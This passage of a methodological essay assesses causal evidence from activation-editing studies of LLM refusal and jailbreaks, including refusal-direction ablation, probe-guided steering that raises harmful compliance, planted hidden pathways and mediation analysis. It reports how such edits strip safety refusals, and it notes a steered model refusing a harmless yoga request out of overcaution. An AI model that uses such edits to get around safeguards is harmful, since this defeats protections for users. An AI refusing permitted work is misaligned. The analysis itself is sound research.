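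They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem. All updates at a position pass through it, so an earlier part of the model can't send the same signal around the patch at that position. Most edits in jailbreak research are to the residual stream, so this is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out hidden pathways in later layers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a good direction can fail this test. In the small network, they removed the ineffective part of the third unit's direction, and patching along the remainder gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But they left the remainder at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, brings the output back to 5. The rescaled test also gives 5 for the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, so in this network it can't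 distinguish the two directions.

Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that natural activations vary along dimensions that later layers ignore, so a direction that describes this variation will often have a part that has no effect on the output. They regard this as a fact about the geometry of representations and reject the word "illusion". They add that changing 4.2% of answers is too weak a result to count as finding anything, since GPT-2 is 91.6% accurate on the task.

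This last objection has some force for the MLP direction, although Makelov and colleagues argue that several parts of the model contribute to the task, so it is significant that patching one part removes half of the preference. The objection is weaker against their factual recall experiments. Patching along single directions changed the model's answers, for example from "Paris" to "Rome" as the location of the Eiffel Tower, while patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

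Both sides accept that the patch changes the output and so, in effect, that the projection onto the patched direction is causally relevant. They disagree about whether this reveals a variable that the model uses. If X is the information about word order on which GPT-2 normally relies, the MLP patch is fat-handed, because it opens a second route to the answer. That is a serious flaw for question 3, about how real jailbreaks work.

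### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a way to recognise suspicious results. They prove that if one divides an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have more effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the small network, the three directions in the table change the output by +4, +4 and −4, and patching the whole activation changes it by +4.

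DAS often finds such parts. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it on the last activation before the output in six small models, using a film-review task. Patching along the resulting direction moved the answer between 2.0 and 4.8 times as far as patching the whole activation. The usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that it targeted the effect of patching the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. So a larger effect is not in itself better evidence that a direction represents a concept. Even patching the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept had a larger effect than patching the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%).

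In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers can detect hidden pathways. They planted pathways in four language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers didn't change. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off after an edit to tell which successful edits had depended on them.

Distance from natural activations was a poor guide to whether a successful edit worked through a planted pathway. On a task about the gender of pronouns, the distance to the nearest natural activation had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46 for detecting such edits, where guessing scores 0.5. They tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successful edits.

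Liu and Chen got better results with a test further downstream. They reran the model while keeping each later neuron within its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This detected the wrong route with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When only the combination of values was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also accounted for combinations helped in some cases but not others.

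DAS tended to use the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways were of the more visible kinds, they accounted for most of the effect in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. Liu and Chen designed these pathways to have strong effects, so the figures don't indicate how common the problem is in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons leaving their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful edits on a grammar task did, but only when the researchers kept DAS away from the directions the model most plausibly uses.

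### Completeness and selectivity

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) proposes two measures of how precisely an edit changes its target. Completeness measures how fully the edit gives the target property its intended value. Selectivity measures how well the edit leaves other properties unchanged, which is roughly what M4 requires. Both measures use validation probes, which are trained on separate data from any probe used to make the edit.

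Let P be a validation probe's probabilities for the target property after the edit, and P* the intended probabilities. Completeness for an edit that sets a new value is

C = 1 − δ(P, P*),

where δ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. If an edit should turn "singular" into "plural" and the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. For an edit that removes a property, the intended result is equal probabilities for all k values, and Canby and colleagues multiply δ by k/(k − 1) so that completeness still runs from 0 to 1. If the probe still gives "singular" 0.9 after such an edit, δ is 0.4 and completeness is only 0.2.

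Selectivity compares a probe for some other property before and after the edit:

S = 1 − δ(after, before)/m,

where m is the largest change possible from the starting probabilities. If they move from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, δ is 0.2 and m is 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75. Reliability is the harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either score is low. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but has little completeness.

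Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The target was the number of the subject, "boy", which determines the correct verb. The other property was the number of the noun nearest the verb, "keys". These are the results in the last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength:

| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
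|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear push to the opposite value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Probe-guided | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Probe-guided | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Probe-guided | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was reliable at every depth. The probe-guided methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. Removal was the least reliable in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that this is because every English sentence has a subject with grammatical number, so an activation with that property removed matches no natural one. Removal may also have seemed unreliable because the validation probes, which had never seen such activations, gave misleading readings. Removal methods also differ from one another. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing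 with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found that mean projection and LEACE remove information in a more targeted way.

More reliable edits generally had more effect on BERT's choice of verb. But the probe-guided methods had their largest effect at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where selectivity had dropped sharply. A researcher who chose the strength with the largest effect would therefore have chosen a less selective edit.

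*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to two newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. It reports that a new method, HDMI, achieves perfect completeness on both and higher reliability than AlterRep and two probe-guided methods in nearly all tests.

These tests concern grammar, where researchers know which property should matter and can label the alternatives. For jailbreaks, a selectivity score would cover only features that had a trained validation probe, so the edit might have changed a feature the score didn't cover. A high completeness score also shows only that the edit changed the information a probe detects, which may not be the information later layers use.

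### Which controls answer which threats

Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, require that the effects of an edit fit the hypothesis about the feature and can't be put down to mere perturbation. No single control establishes this, because the edit can go wrong in several ways:

| Threat | Control |
|---|---|
| Any push of that size would change the answer | Random directions of equal size |
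| The edit damages the model in general | A limit on side effects, and a check that answers are coherent |
| The edit changes another feature that matters | Off-target measures such as selectivity |
| The activation is one that no prompt would produce | Values taken from real prompts, and a test in several contexts |
| The effect appears only at an extreme strength | A dose-response curve |
| The researcher chose the edit by its results | Held-out prompts, requests and attack methods |
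| The edit works through a dormant route | Comparison with patching the whole activation, and limits on later neurons |

A random direction is a weak control because it barely moves the feature being tested. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given feature is typically about 0.02, so adding a random vector of length 10 moves the activation only about 0.2 along that feature. A more demanding control uses the difference between the activations of two random prompts, or the direction of an unrelated concept, scaled to the same length as the edit being tested. Matching α is not enough, because the same value can produce edits of very different sizes in different methods. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares methods by the normalised distance between the original and edited activations.

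A researcher can limit side effects as Sadeghi and Becker did, by holding the change in predictions on neutral text at a fixed level. Bhalla and colleagues had a language model rate the coherence of each answer, and found that successful edits often made answers less coherent. Checking coherence is essential if compliance is the outcome, because a damaged model may stop refusing without giving a usable answer, and a researcher who counted only refusals would mistake the damage for compliance. Neutral text won't reveal side effects that occur only with harmful requests, so the researcher also needs to measure off-target effects on those requests.

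To plot a dose-response curve, the researcher moves the feature in small steps in both directions and measures compliance at each step. If compliance rises gradually across the range of projections that prompts produce, the effect doesn't depend on an extreme value. If compliance changes only beyond that range, the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary prompts. A smooth curve doesn't rule out a fat-handed edit. In the persona example, each unit along r raises the projection onto q by 0.3, so compliance could rise steadily with the dose even if only the persona mattered. The researcher could check this by repeating the experiment along r − 0.3q, which leaves the persona unchanged.

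## Causal relevance to compliance: the main experiments

Suppose a researcher edits a model's activations and the model then complies more often. If F is the feature that the edit was meant to change, the researcher can argue as follows:

1. The edit changed F, independently of the prompt's other effects on compliance.
2. Compliance changed.
3. Nothing else that the edit did explains the change in compliance.
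4. So F is causally relevant to compliance.

Together, Premises 1 and 3 mean roughly that the edit was an intervention on F. If the premises are true, anyone who accepts Woodward's sufficient condition, SC, must accept the conclusion.

Whether these premises are true depends on what F is. If F is the whole set of activations that the researcher edited, premise 3 holds almost automatically, because the researcher changed nothing else. If F is the projection onto a direction, the researcher also has to show that no other relevant feature changed with it. And if F has a name, such as "refusal" or "jailbreak success", the researcher needs evidence that the edited quantity represents what the name describes.

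### Removing and adding a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages. They repeated this at different layers and token positions, which gave them many candidate directions.

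They chose among the candidate directions by testing them on a separate set of validation prompts. Removing the direction had to make the model less likely to refuse harmful instructions while leaving its predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, and adding it had to make the model refuse harmless instructions. They ran the main tests on new prompts, so choosing the direction by its effect did not inflate the results.

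The removal test applied directional ablation while the models processed 100 harmful instructions, and Llama-3 8B's refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%. The addition test added the difference vector to the activations at one layer while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse these too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

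Arditi and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". But an answer can lack such a phrase and still not comply. One edited model, asked to prove that the Earth is flat, politely explained that it isn't. The researchers therefore also used a classifier to judge whether each answer was unsafe. For Llama-3 8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 3% to 85%. Some answers neither refused nor gave harmful content, but the increase in compliance is still far too large to be due to chance.

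The size of the effect depended on the model and its system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer. On 159 other harmful requests, ablation raised compliance in three Qwen models from less than 10% to about 80%. In three Llama-2 models with their default system prompt, it raised compliance from almost zero to between 4% and 23%. Without that prompt, the ablated Llama-2 models complied with 61% to 80% of requests. Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. The Llama-2 results count against "necessary", since the models with the system prompt still withheld most of the harmful answers after ablation. But causal relevance requires only that ablation change compliance in some circumstances.

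Ablation changes the projection by setting it to zero whatever the prompt, which satisfies premise 1. But Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and token position, which means changing at least 1,600 projections at once for a 50-token prompt in a 32-layer model. The test shows that these projections matter together, but not which of them matter. The addition test is more specific about the layer but also covered all token positions.

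General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for the result. Damage might stop a model from refusing, but it wouldn't also make the model refuse harmless requests when the researchers added the feature instead of removing it. Most models also did about as well as before on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. All 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on it. Arditi and colleagues suggest that scores fell because many of the questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

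The edited Llama-3 8B could still write a refusal sentence when asked to repeat one, which suggests that ablation does more than prevent the model from writing the usual words of a refusal.

Arditi and colleagues also lowered refusal by subtracting the difference vector at one layer instead of ablating the direction throughout the model. In Llama-3 8B, both edits reduced refusals to 1%, and the shares of unsafe answers were 84% and 85%. Subtraction disrupted the model much more, raising its cross-entropy loss (a measure of prediction error) on its own ordinary answers from 0.195 to 0.441, compared with 0.213 for ablation. Since the less disruptive edit worked just as well, the disruption probably doesn't explain the effect. But both edits moved activations along the same direction, so both would also have changed any other feature that overlapped with it.

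The paper reports no test with random directions. This is a minor gap, since a random direction is a weak control. Comparing with directions for unrelated concepts would have been more informative.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering towards an unrelated trait also raised harmful compliance, and that removing the part of the vector aligned with the refusal direction reduced this effect. This is further evidence that the refusal direction affects compliance. However, *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found that removing this overlap does not fully restore safety, so the refusal direction isn't the only factor.

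The direction might represent harm rather than refusal, because Arditi and colleagues derived it by comparing harmful with harmless instructions. They found some evidence for this in four base models, which have not yet been trained to refuse. Harmful prompts produced activations that pointed strongly along the direction in these models too. The researchers suggest that safety training uses an existing representation. Gemma's answer about yoga also fits this reading, since the model described a harmless activity as dangerous. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could represent harm, danger or something with no simple description. Later researchers have found more than one direction that affects refusal.

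The experiments therefore show that the edited activations are causally relevant to compliance. They also provide strong evidence that the projection onto the direction is causally relevant, because raising and lowering it had opposite effects and two ways of lowering it gave nearly the same result. They don't show that the direction represents refusal. The two tests also don't provide evidence about a feature for jailbreak success, because Arditi and colleagues neither derived the direction from jailbreaks nor used jailbreak prompts in these tests.

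### Pushing towards predicted jailbreak success

Kirch and colleagues came closer to testing such a feature, because they based their edits on probes trained to predict whether jailbreaks succeed. For the linear probe, they added a multiple of its weight vector to the activations. For the MLP probe, they used the gradient of its output. Before conversion to a probability, that output is

p = c + Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, uⱼ·h + bⱼ),

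where j runs over the probe's eight hidden units. A unit is active when the expression uⱼ·h + bⱼ is positive. The gradient of p is the sum of vⱼuⱼ over the active units, so it depends on which units the activation h makes active. With eight units there are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, including the one in which no unit is active and the gradient is zero. Each small step therefore follows one of at most 255 directions.

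Kirch and colleagues repeated such steps to move the probe's output towards a target, taking larger steps when the output was further away. The direction and size of the MLP-guided push therefore depended on the activation, whereas the linear push was the same for every activation. The researchers also pushed in the opposite direction to make the models comply less, and compared this with fine-tuning the models for safety on the same data.

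They tested the edits on 100 plain harmful requests, which none of the jailbreak methods had modified. The table gives the percentage of requests with which each model complied:

| Model | No push | Linear push | MLP-guided push | Linear push, reversed | MLP-guided push, reversed | Safety fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b-it | 21 | 34 | 53 | 13 | 0 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 17 | 39 | 11 | 9 | 4 |
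| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 20 | 39 | 13 | 2 | 9 |
| Ministral-8B | 45 | 54 | 54 | 25 | 1 | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14 | 14 | 20 | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Mean | 21.0 | 27.8 | 41.0 | 15.2 | 4.8 | 11.8 |

On average, the MLP-guided push nearly doubled harmful compliance. The effect was large in Gemma and both Llama models. In Qwen it was only 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5 points assuming the two runs are independent, so it could be due to chance. The strongest prompt-based attack on each model had a higher average success rate, 49.4%.

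The reversed MLP-guided push reduced compliance to an average of 4.8%, compared with 11.8% for fine-tuning. Much of this advantage comes from Gemma, where fine-tuning didn't help. Over the other four models, compliance averaged 6.0% with the push and 9.3% with fine-tuning, and fine-tuning did better on Llama-3.1. Kirch and colleagues fine-tuned the models for only one pass through the data, so these results don't show how the push would compare with more thorough safety training.

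Premise 2 is therefore true for most of the models when the push increases compliance. The grader doesn't count vague or incoherent answers as compliant, so damage to the model shouldn't have inflated the increase. The decreases are harder to interpret, because a model that refuses everything or writes nonsense also complies with fewer harmful requests. Kirch and colleagues required at least 90% of answers to be coherent, but their check was lenient, testing for things like a noun, a verb and a sentence with a subject.

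The workshop version, which studied only Gemma, also measured compliance with harmless requests. Under the reversed MLP-guided push, Gemma complied with 6% of harmful requests, and its compliance with harmless requests was 10.2 times as high, or about 61%. The push may therefore have made the model less helpful as well as safer.

### What the probe detected and what the push changed

Premise 1 is less secure here than in the refusal experiments, because the probes and the pushes involved different activations:

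| | Probe in training | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Average over all layers | One middle layer |
| Token position | Last token of the prompt | Every token of the prompt and the answer |
| Prompts | Mostly jailbreak attempts | Plain harmful requests |

The difference in layers may not be a serious problem for the linear probe. If a researcher adds a vector δ to the residual stream halfway through the model, δ stays in the sum at later layers. If those layers did not react to it, the average over all layers would change by about δ/2. The probe's output would therefore rise unless later layers counteracted the change.

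The difference matters more for the MLP probe. Kirch and colleagues calculated the gradient from the middle layer's activation alone, although they had trained the probe on averages. That activation may turn on different hidden units than the average would, so the push might point in the wrong direction for the average. They don't report how the push changed the probe's output on its usual input, so we can't be sure that they changed the feature the probe had learned to detect.

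Kirch and colleagues say that they intervene on features of the prompt that precede compliance. The probes did detect such features, but the pushes continued while the model wrote its answer. They might therefore have worked by keeping the model from switching to a refusal partway through, rather than by changing how it processed the prompt. Applying the push only at the last prompt token would be a better test of their claim.

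The plain requests contained no jailbreak method, so the push can't have worked by strengthening an attack already in the prompt. This helps answer the worry that the probes detected only attack types. If the probe had detected only a by-product of those attacks, like a barometer's needle, pushing along its gradient should not have raised compliance.

But the push could have worked by imitating one successful type of attack. If many successful prompts used a persona, for example, the probe might have learned to detect the persona, and the push could increase compliance by adding that persona to a plain request. The persona would then be causally relevant, but not a general feature of jailbreak success. Kirch and colleagues also didn't test whether the reversed push stops actual jailbreaks, as a defence would need to.

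### Side effects and missing controls

The main control for premise 3 limited how much the edits could reduce a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. By this measure, the MLP-guided push did less damage than the linear push, even though it had a larger effect on compliance. It changed no model's score by more than 0.1 percentage points, while the linear push lowered scores by at most 1 point.

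MMLU scores might have stayed the same because the push barely changed the activations on exam questions. If none of the probe's hidden units were active on those questions, the gradient would have been zero and the push would have had no effect. The scores would then be weak evidence about side effects on harmful requests, where the push did change the activations.

The opposite effects of the two MLP-guided pushes provide better evidence against general damage. On average, one raised compliance by 20 points and the other lowered it by 16. If any disturbance of the activations made models comply more, both pushes should have raised compliance. The comparison is only approximate, because each push followed its own gradient and could use different settings.

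This still doesn't show that a feature specific to jailbreak success was responsible. Both results could also occur if the push overlapped with a direction for harm or refusal. Kirch and colleagues report no comparison with random directions, directions for unrelated concepts, or the direction Arditi and colleagues found. They also don't report the sizes of the pushes or match them between methods.

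A good control for the MLP-guided push would be to train a second MLP on shuffled success labels and use its gradient in the same way, with pushes of the same length. If these pushes increased compliance as much as the original ones, the effect could not depend on what the original probe had learned about success.

### Does a stronger effect imply a non-linear feature?

The MLP-guided pushes had larger effects, and Kirch and colleagues conclude from this that models encode jailbreak success non-linearly. The probes' accuracy doesn't support this conclusion, since the linear probes predicted success at least as well as the MLPs on all five models.

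The MLP-guided push might have been more effective simply because it was tailored to each activation. Suppose a model complies whenever its projection onto one direction is at least 9, so that the feature is completely linear. Three prompts have projections of 2, 5 and 8. The table compares adding 5 to every projection with raising each one to 10:

| Starting projection | After adding 5 | After raising to 10 | Size of the tailored push |
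|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7, refuses | 10, complies | 8 |
| 5 | 10, complies | 10, complies | 5 |
| 8 | 13, complies | 10, complies | 2 |

Both methods push by 5 on average and in the same direction, but the tailored push makes all three prompts succeed, while the uniform push makes only two succeed. Inferring a non-linear feature from this difference would be a mistake. The MLP-guided push has a similar advantage, because it moves an activation further when the probe's output is further below the target.

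The comparison may have been unfair to linear features in other ways. Kirch and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings for the MLP-guided push in each direction, but only five strengths for the linear one. They also chose the form of the MLP-guided push because it gave the best results. And a linear probe's weights are often a poor direction for steering, as Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness. Arditi and colleagues almost eliminated refusal in some models with a difference of means, which is also linear. They used different prompts and edits from Kirch and colleagues, so the two studies' numbers aren't directly comparable, but a weak effect from one linear direction doesn't show that linear edits in general are weak.

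The appendices of Kirch and colleagues contain further evidence against the conclusion. They repeated the experiment at other layers, and with probes trained only on the middle layer. The table gives mean compliance across the five models, which was 21.0% without a push:

| Probe trained on | Layer pushed | Linear push | MLP-guided push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over layers | Middle (main experiment) | 27.8% | 41.0% |
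| Average over layers | Early | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| Average over layers | Late | 21.8% | 24.8% |
| Middle layer | Middle | 33.4% | 22.0% |

In the last row, the probe was trained on the same layer that the researchers pushed, so this experiment comes closest to changing what the probe detected. Here the linear push was clearly more effective than the MLP-guided push, which had almost no effect. When reversed, the linear push reduced compliance to 13.2%, compared with 16.2% for the MLP-guided push. Kirch and colleagues did not apply the MMLU limit in the last three rows, so some of these pushes may have damaged the model more than those in the main experiment. But if the MLP's advantage came from a non-linear feature in the activations, one would not expect that advantage to disappear when the probe and the push used the same layer.

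The result for Gemma also varied between versions of the study. In the workshop version, which used single-layer probes, the MLP-guided push raised compliance from 17% to 74%, and the linear push raised it to 26%. In the later experiment with single-layer probes, the MLP-guided push raised compliance from 21% to 23%, and the linear push raised it to 34%. The set-ups differed somewhat, for instance in the layers they used, but a conclusion about how Gemma encodes jailbreak success shouldn't depend so much on such details.

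The probe's type doesn't reliably predict the size of the effect either. Transformer probes are also non-linear, but in the main experiment, pushes based on them raised compliance to only 24.4%, less than the linear pushes did.

Two findings favour Kirch and colleagues. When they reversed the pushes, the MLP probes trained on the average over layers did better than the linear ones at every depth. Canby and colleagues found that non-linear edits to BERT were more reliable than linear ones in early and middle layers. They suggest that evidence for linear representations from the first or last layers may not hold for the layers between. However, Canby and colleagues also found a trade-off between completeness and selectivity, and Kirch and colleagues report neither measure. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) similarly notes that more powerful non-linear edits may change the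 target more completely but also do more collateral damage, which makes their effects harder to attribute to the target.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing MLP-guided pushes with linear pushes of the same length that are also tailored to each activation. They could also add the average MLP-guided push to every activation. If the average worked nearly as well as the individual pushes, a single direction would account for most of the effect.

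The experiments of Kirch and colleagues so far establish that the activations they edited are causally relevant to compliance in most of the models. Something the MLP probe detects is plausibly causally relevant too, since pushes based on its gradient worked in both directions, but the mismatch between the probe and the push and the lack of matched controls leave this uncertain. The case for the linear probe's direction is similar, though the effects were smaller in the main experiment and larger when the probe and the push used the same layer.

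The evidence is weakest for a feature called "jailbreak success". That label is only another name for the outcome, and the experiments don't identify which property of successful prompts the probes detected. The researchers also used no jailbreak prompts when they changed the activations. Even if the pushes changed exactly the feature the probes learned, real jailbreaks might produce compliance in another way.

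## Mediation: the part of an effect that passes through a feature

A jailbreak can change a feature that affects compliance without working through that feature. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request if the projection exceeds 8 or the prompt sets up a certain persona. A plain request has a projection of 4, so steering by 5 makes the model comply. A role-play version of the request sets up the persona and also raises the projection to 6, which is still below the threshold. The model complies because of the persona, and would have complied even if the projection had stayed at 4.

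Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns against joining such links into a chain. In an example Mueller credits to the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. One can safely join the links if the middle variable lies on every path from the first variable to the last, and the first variable can give it any value. A projection normally meets neither condition, because the prompt also affects compliance through the rest of the activations, and steering can produce projections that no prompt would.

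Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular variable, the mediator. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, examined how epidemiologists could separate this part from the rest. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave definitions that also work for non-linear systems such as language models.

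### Four runs of the model

Let X be 0 for a plain request and 1 for its jailbreak version. Let M(0) and M(1) be the feature's values in those two runs, and let Y(x, m) be the probability that the model complies when the prompt is x and the researcher sets the feature to m. The nested counterfactual Y(1, M(0)) is the probability that the model would comply with the jailbreak if the feature had the value it would have had under the plain request.

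Here are made-up compliance rates for the four combinations:

| Prompt | Feature at its plain value | Feature at its jailbreak value |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Jailbreak version | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Pearl's definitions compare these rates:

- The **total effect** is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65.
- The **controlled direct effect** at m is Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), with the feature fixed at the same value m in both runs.
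- The **natural direct effect** is Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. The prompt changes but the feature keeps its plain value.
- The **natural indirect effect** is Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. The prompt stays plain but the feature takes its jailbreak value.

For a single request, the natural direct effect is the controlled direct effect with the feature held at its plain value. The two differ over many requests because the natural effect uses each request's own plain value, while the controlled effect uses one value for all of them.

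The choice of value can determine whether the direct effect is zero. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when receiving a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug is zero, because it is calculated with the patient taking no aspirin, as they would without the drug. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the doctor gives aspirin both with and without the drug.

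Pearl defines no controlled indirect effect. Fixing the mediator blocks the indirect route, but no variable can be fixed to block the direct one. Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect doesn't always give the indirect effect either. Suppose that at some extreme value of the feature, the model complies with both versions of the request 90% of the time. The controlled direct effect there is zero, but it doesn't follow that the whole effect of 0.65 passes through the feature. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that this difference has no clear causal meaning when the cause and the mediator interact.

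### Interaction and the mediated share

In the example, the natural direct and indirect effects add up to only 0.40 of the total 0.65. The rest is the interaction, which exists only because the feature and the other routes change together:

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0)) = 0.70 − 0.20 − 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.25

Moving the feature to its jailbreak value raises compliance by 0.25 under the plain request and by 0.50 under the jailbreak. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls these the pure and the total indirect effect, and makes the same distinction for direct effects. Pearl's natural effects are the pure ones. A pure effect and a total effect together make up the whole, so there are two ways to divide it:

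| Convention | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Mediated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction counted as direct | 0.25 (pure) | 0.40 (total) | 38% |
| Interaction counted as indirect | 0.50 (total) | 0.15 (pure) | 77% |

Both shares are correct, but they measure different effects. A developer can use the total indirect effect to judge a defence that keeps the feature at its plain value, which would reduce compliance with the jailbreak from 0.70 to 0.20. The pure indirect effect is how much the jailbreak's change in the feature would raise compliance without the rest of the jailbreak.

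The two conventions can also disagree completely. Keep the total effect at 0.65, and suppose either that compliance requires both the feature and the other routes, or that one of them is enough:

| What compliance requires | Pure indirect | Pure direct | Interaction | Total indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both the feature and the other routes | 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Either one | 0.65 | 0.65 | −0.65 | 0 |

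*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives a medical example of the first case, in which a drug activates proteins and then works with them to fight the disease. Neither the drug nor the proteins work alone, so the pure direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug cures people. In the second case, a researcher who edits only the jailbreak run will find no indirect effect and may wrongly dismiss the feature.

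It is therefore better to report the interaction separately than to include it in one of the other effects. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) use hypothetical medical cases in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* to show that the interaction has a meaning of its own.

The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. Researchers often measure a change in probability p by the change in its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The same four compliance rates then give a very different picture:

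| Scale | Pure indirect | Pure direct | Interaction | Mediated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 38% or 77% |
| Log-odds | 2.10 | 1.56 | 0.14 | 55% or 59% |

On the log-odds scale, the feature and the other routes contribute almost independently. A developer will care more about the compliance rate, but the interaction on that scale is weak evidence that the model has a special mechanism for combining the feature with the other routes, because it nearly disappears in log-odds.

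### Direct and contributing causes

For Pearl, X has a controlled direct effect on Y if changing X would change Y with the other variables held fixed at some setting. This is nearly the same as Woodward's condition for a direct cause. In the example, the jailbreak raises compliance from 0.05 to 0.20 with the feature held at its plain value, so it is a direct cause of compliance relative to a set containing only the prompt, the feature and compliance.

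The indirect effects test whether the jailbreak is a contributing cause along the route through the feature. The pure indirect effect holds the other routes at the values they take without the jailbreak, and the total indirect effect holds them at the values they take with it. Woodward requires a difference for at least one set of values on the other routes, so either effect establishes a contributing cause if it is nonzero.

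The hiker example shows why one null result is not enough to rule out mediation. With no boulder, ducking makes no difference to survival, so the pure indirect effect is zero. With a boulder coming, the hiker survives only by ducking, so the total indirect effect is large. This indirect effect exactly offsets the boulder's direct effect, which is to kill a hiker who does not duck.

When effects offset each other like this, a mediated share is meaningless. In the birth control example, the total effect is zero, so one can't express the indirect effect as a share of it.

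### From patients to language models

Nested counterfactuals are hard to measure in medicine. To observe Y(1, M(0)) for the patient who takes aspirin, a doctor would have to give the drug while holding aspirin at the amount the patient would have taken without the drug. The doctor can't observe that amount while the patient is on the drug. Robins and Greenland showed that randomising the treatment does not separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where each patient receives the treatment and the alternative at different times.

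Epidemiologists have long debated whether to estimate such quantities at all. Naimi (2014) reviews objections to these "cross-world" counterfactuals, which combine an outcome under one treatment with a mediator value from another and require independence assumptions that span both treatments. In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) describe a way to define direct effects in terms of interventions instead, which they developed from their analysis of a thought experiment by Pearl.

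With a language model, a researcher can run both prompts, save the feature's values, and run each prompt again with the value from the other. This is activation patching along a direction, and it gives Y(1, M(0)) and Y(0, M(1)) directly. Because the researcher sets both the prompt and the feature, no unmeasured variable can influence both the feature and compliance, as a patient's general health might influence both mediator and outcome in a medical study. The usual assumptions about confounding are therefore largely unnecessary, although the patch can still be fat-handed.

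The researcher still has to choose the mediator. Copying every activation in a layer from the jailbreak run into the plain run would exactly reproduce the jailbreak's effect on the first token of the answer, however the jailbreak worked. The mediated share would be 100%, but the researcher would learn nothing about the mechanism. A single projection is more informative, but the effect can bypass it much more easily.

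The measured effect also depends on the comparison prompt. Comparing a successful jailbreak with the plain request measures the effect of the whole attack. To measure what distinguishes success from failure, which is closer to what a probe for jailbreak success learns to predict, researchers can instead compare the jailbreak with a failed attempt by the same method. Since these prompts usually differ in length, they must also decide which token positions correspond.

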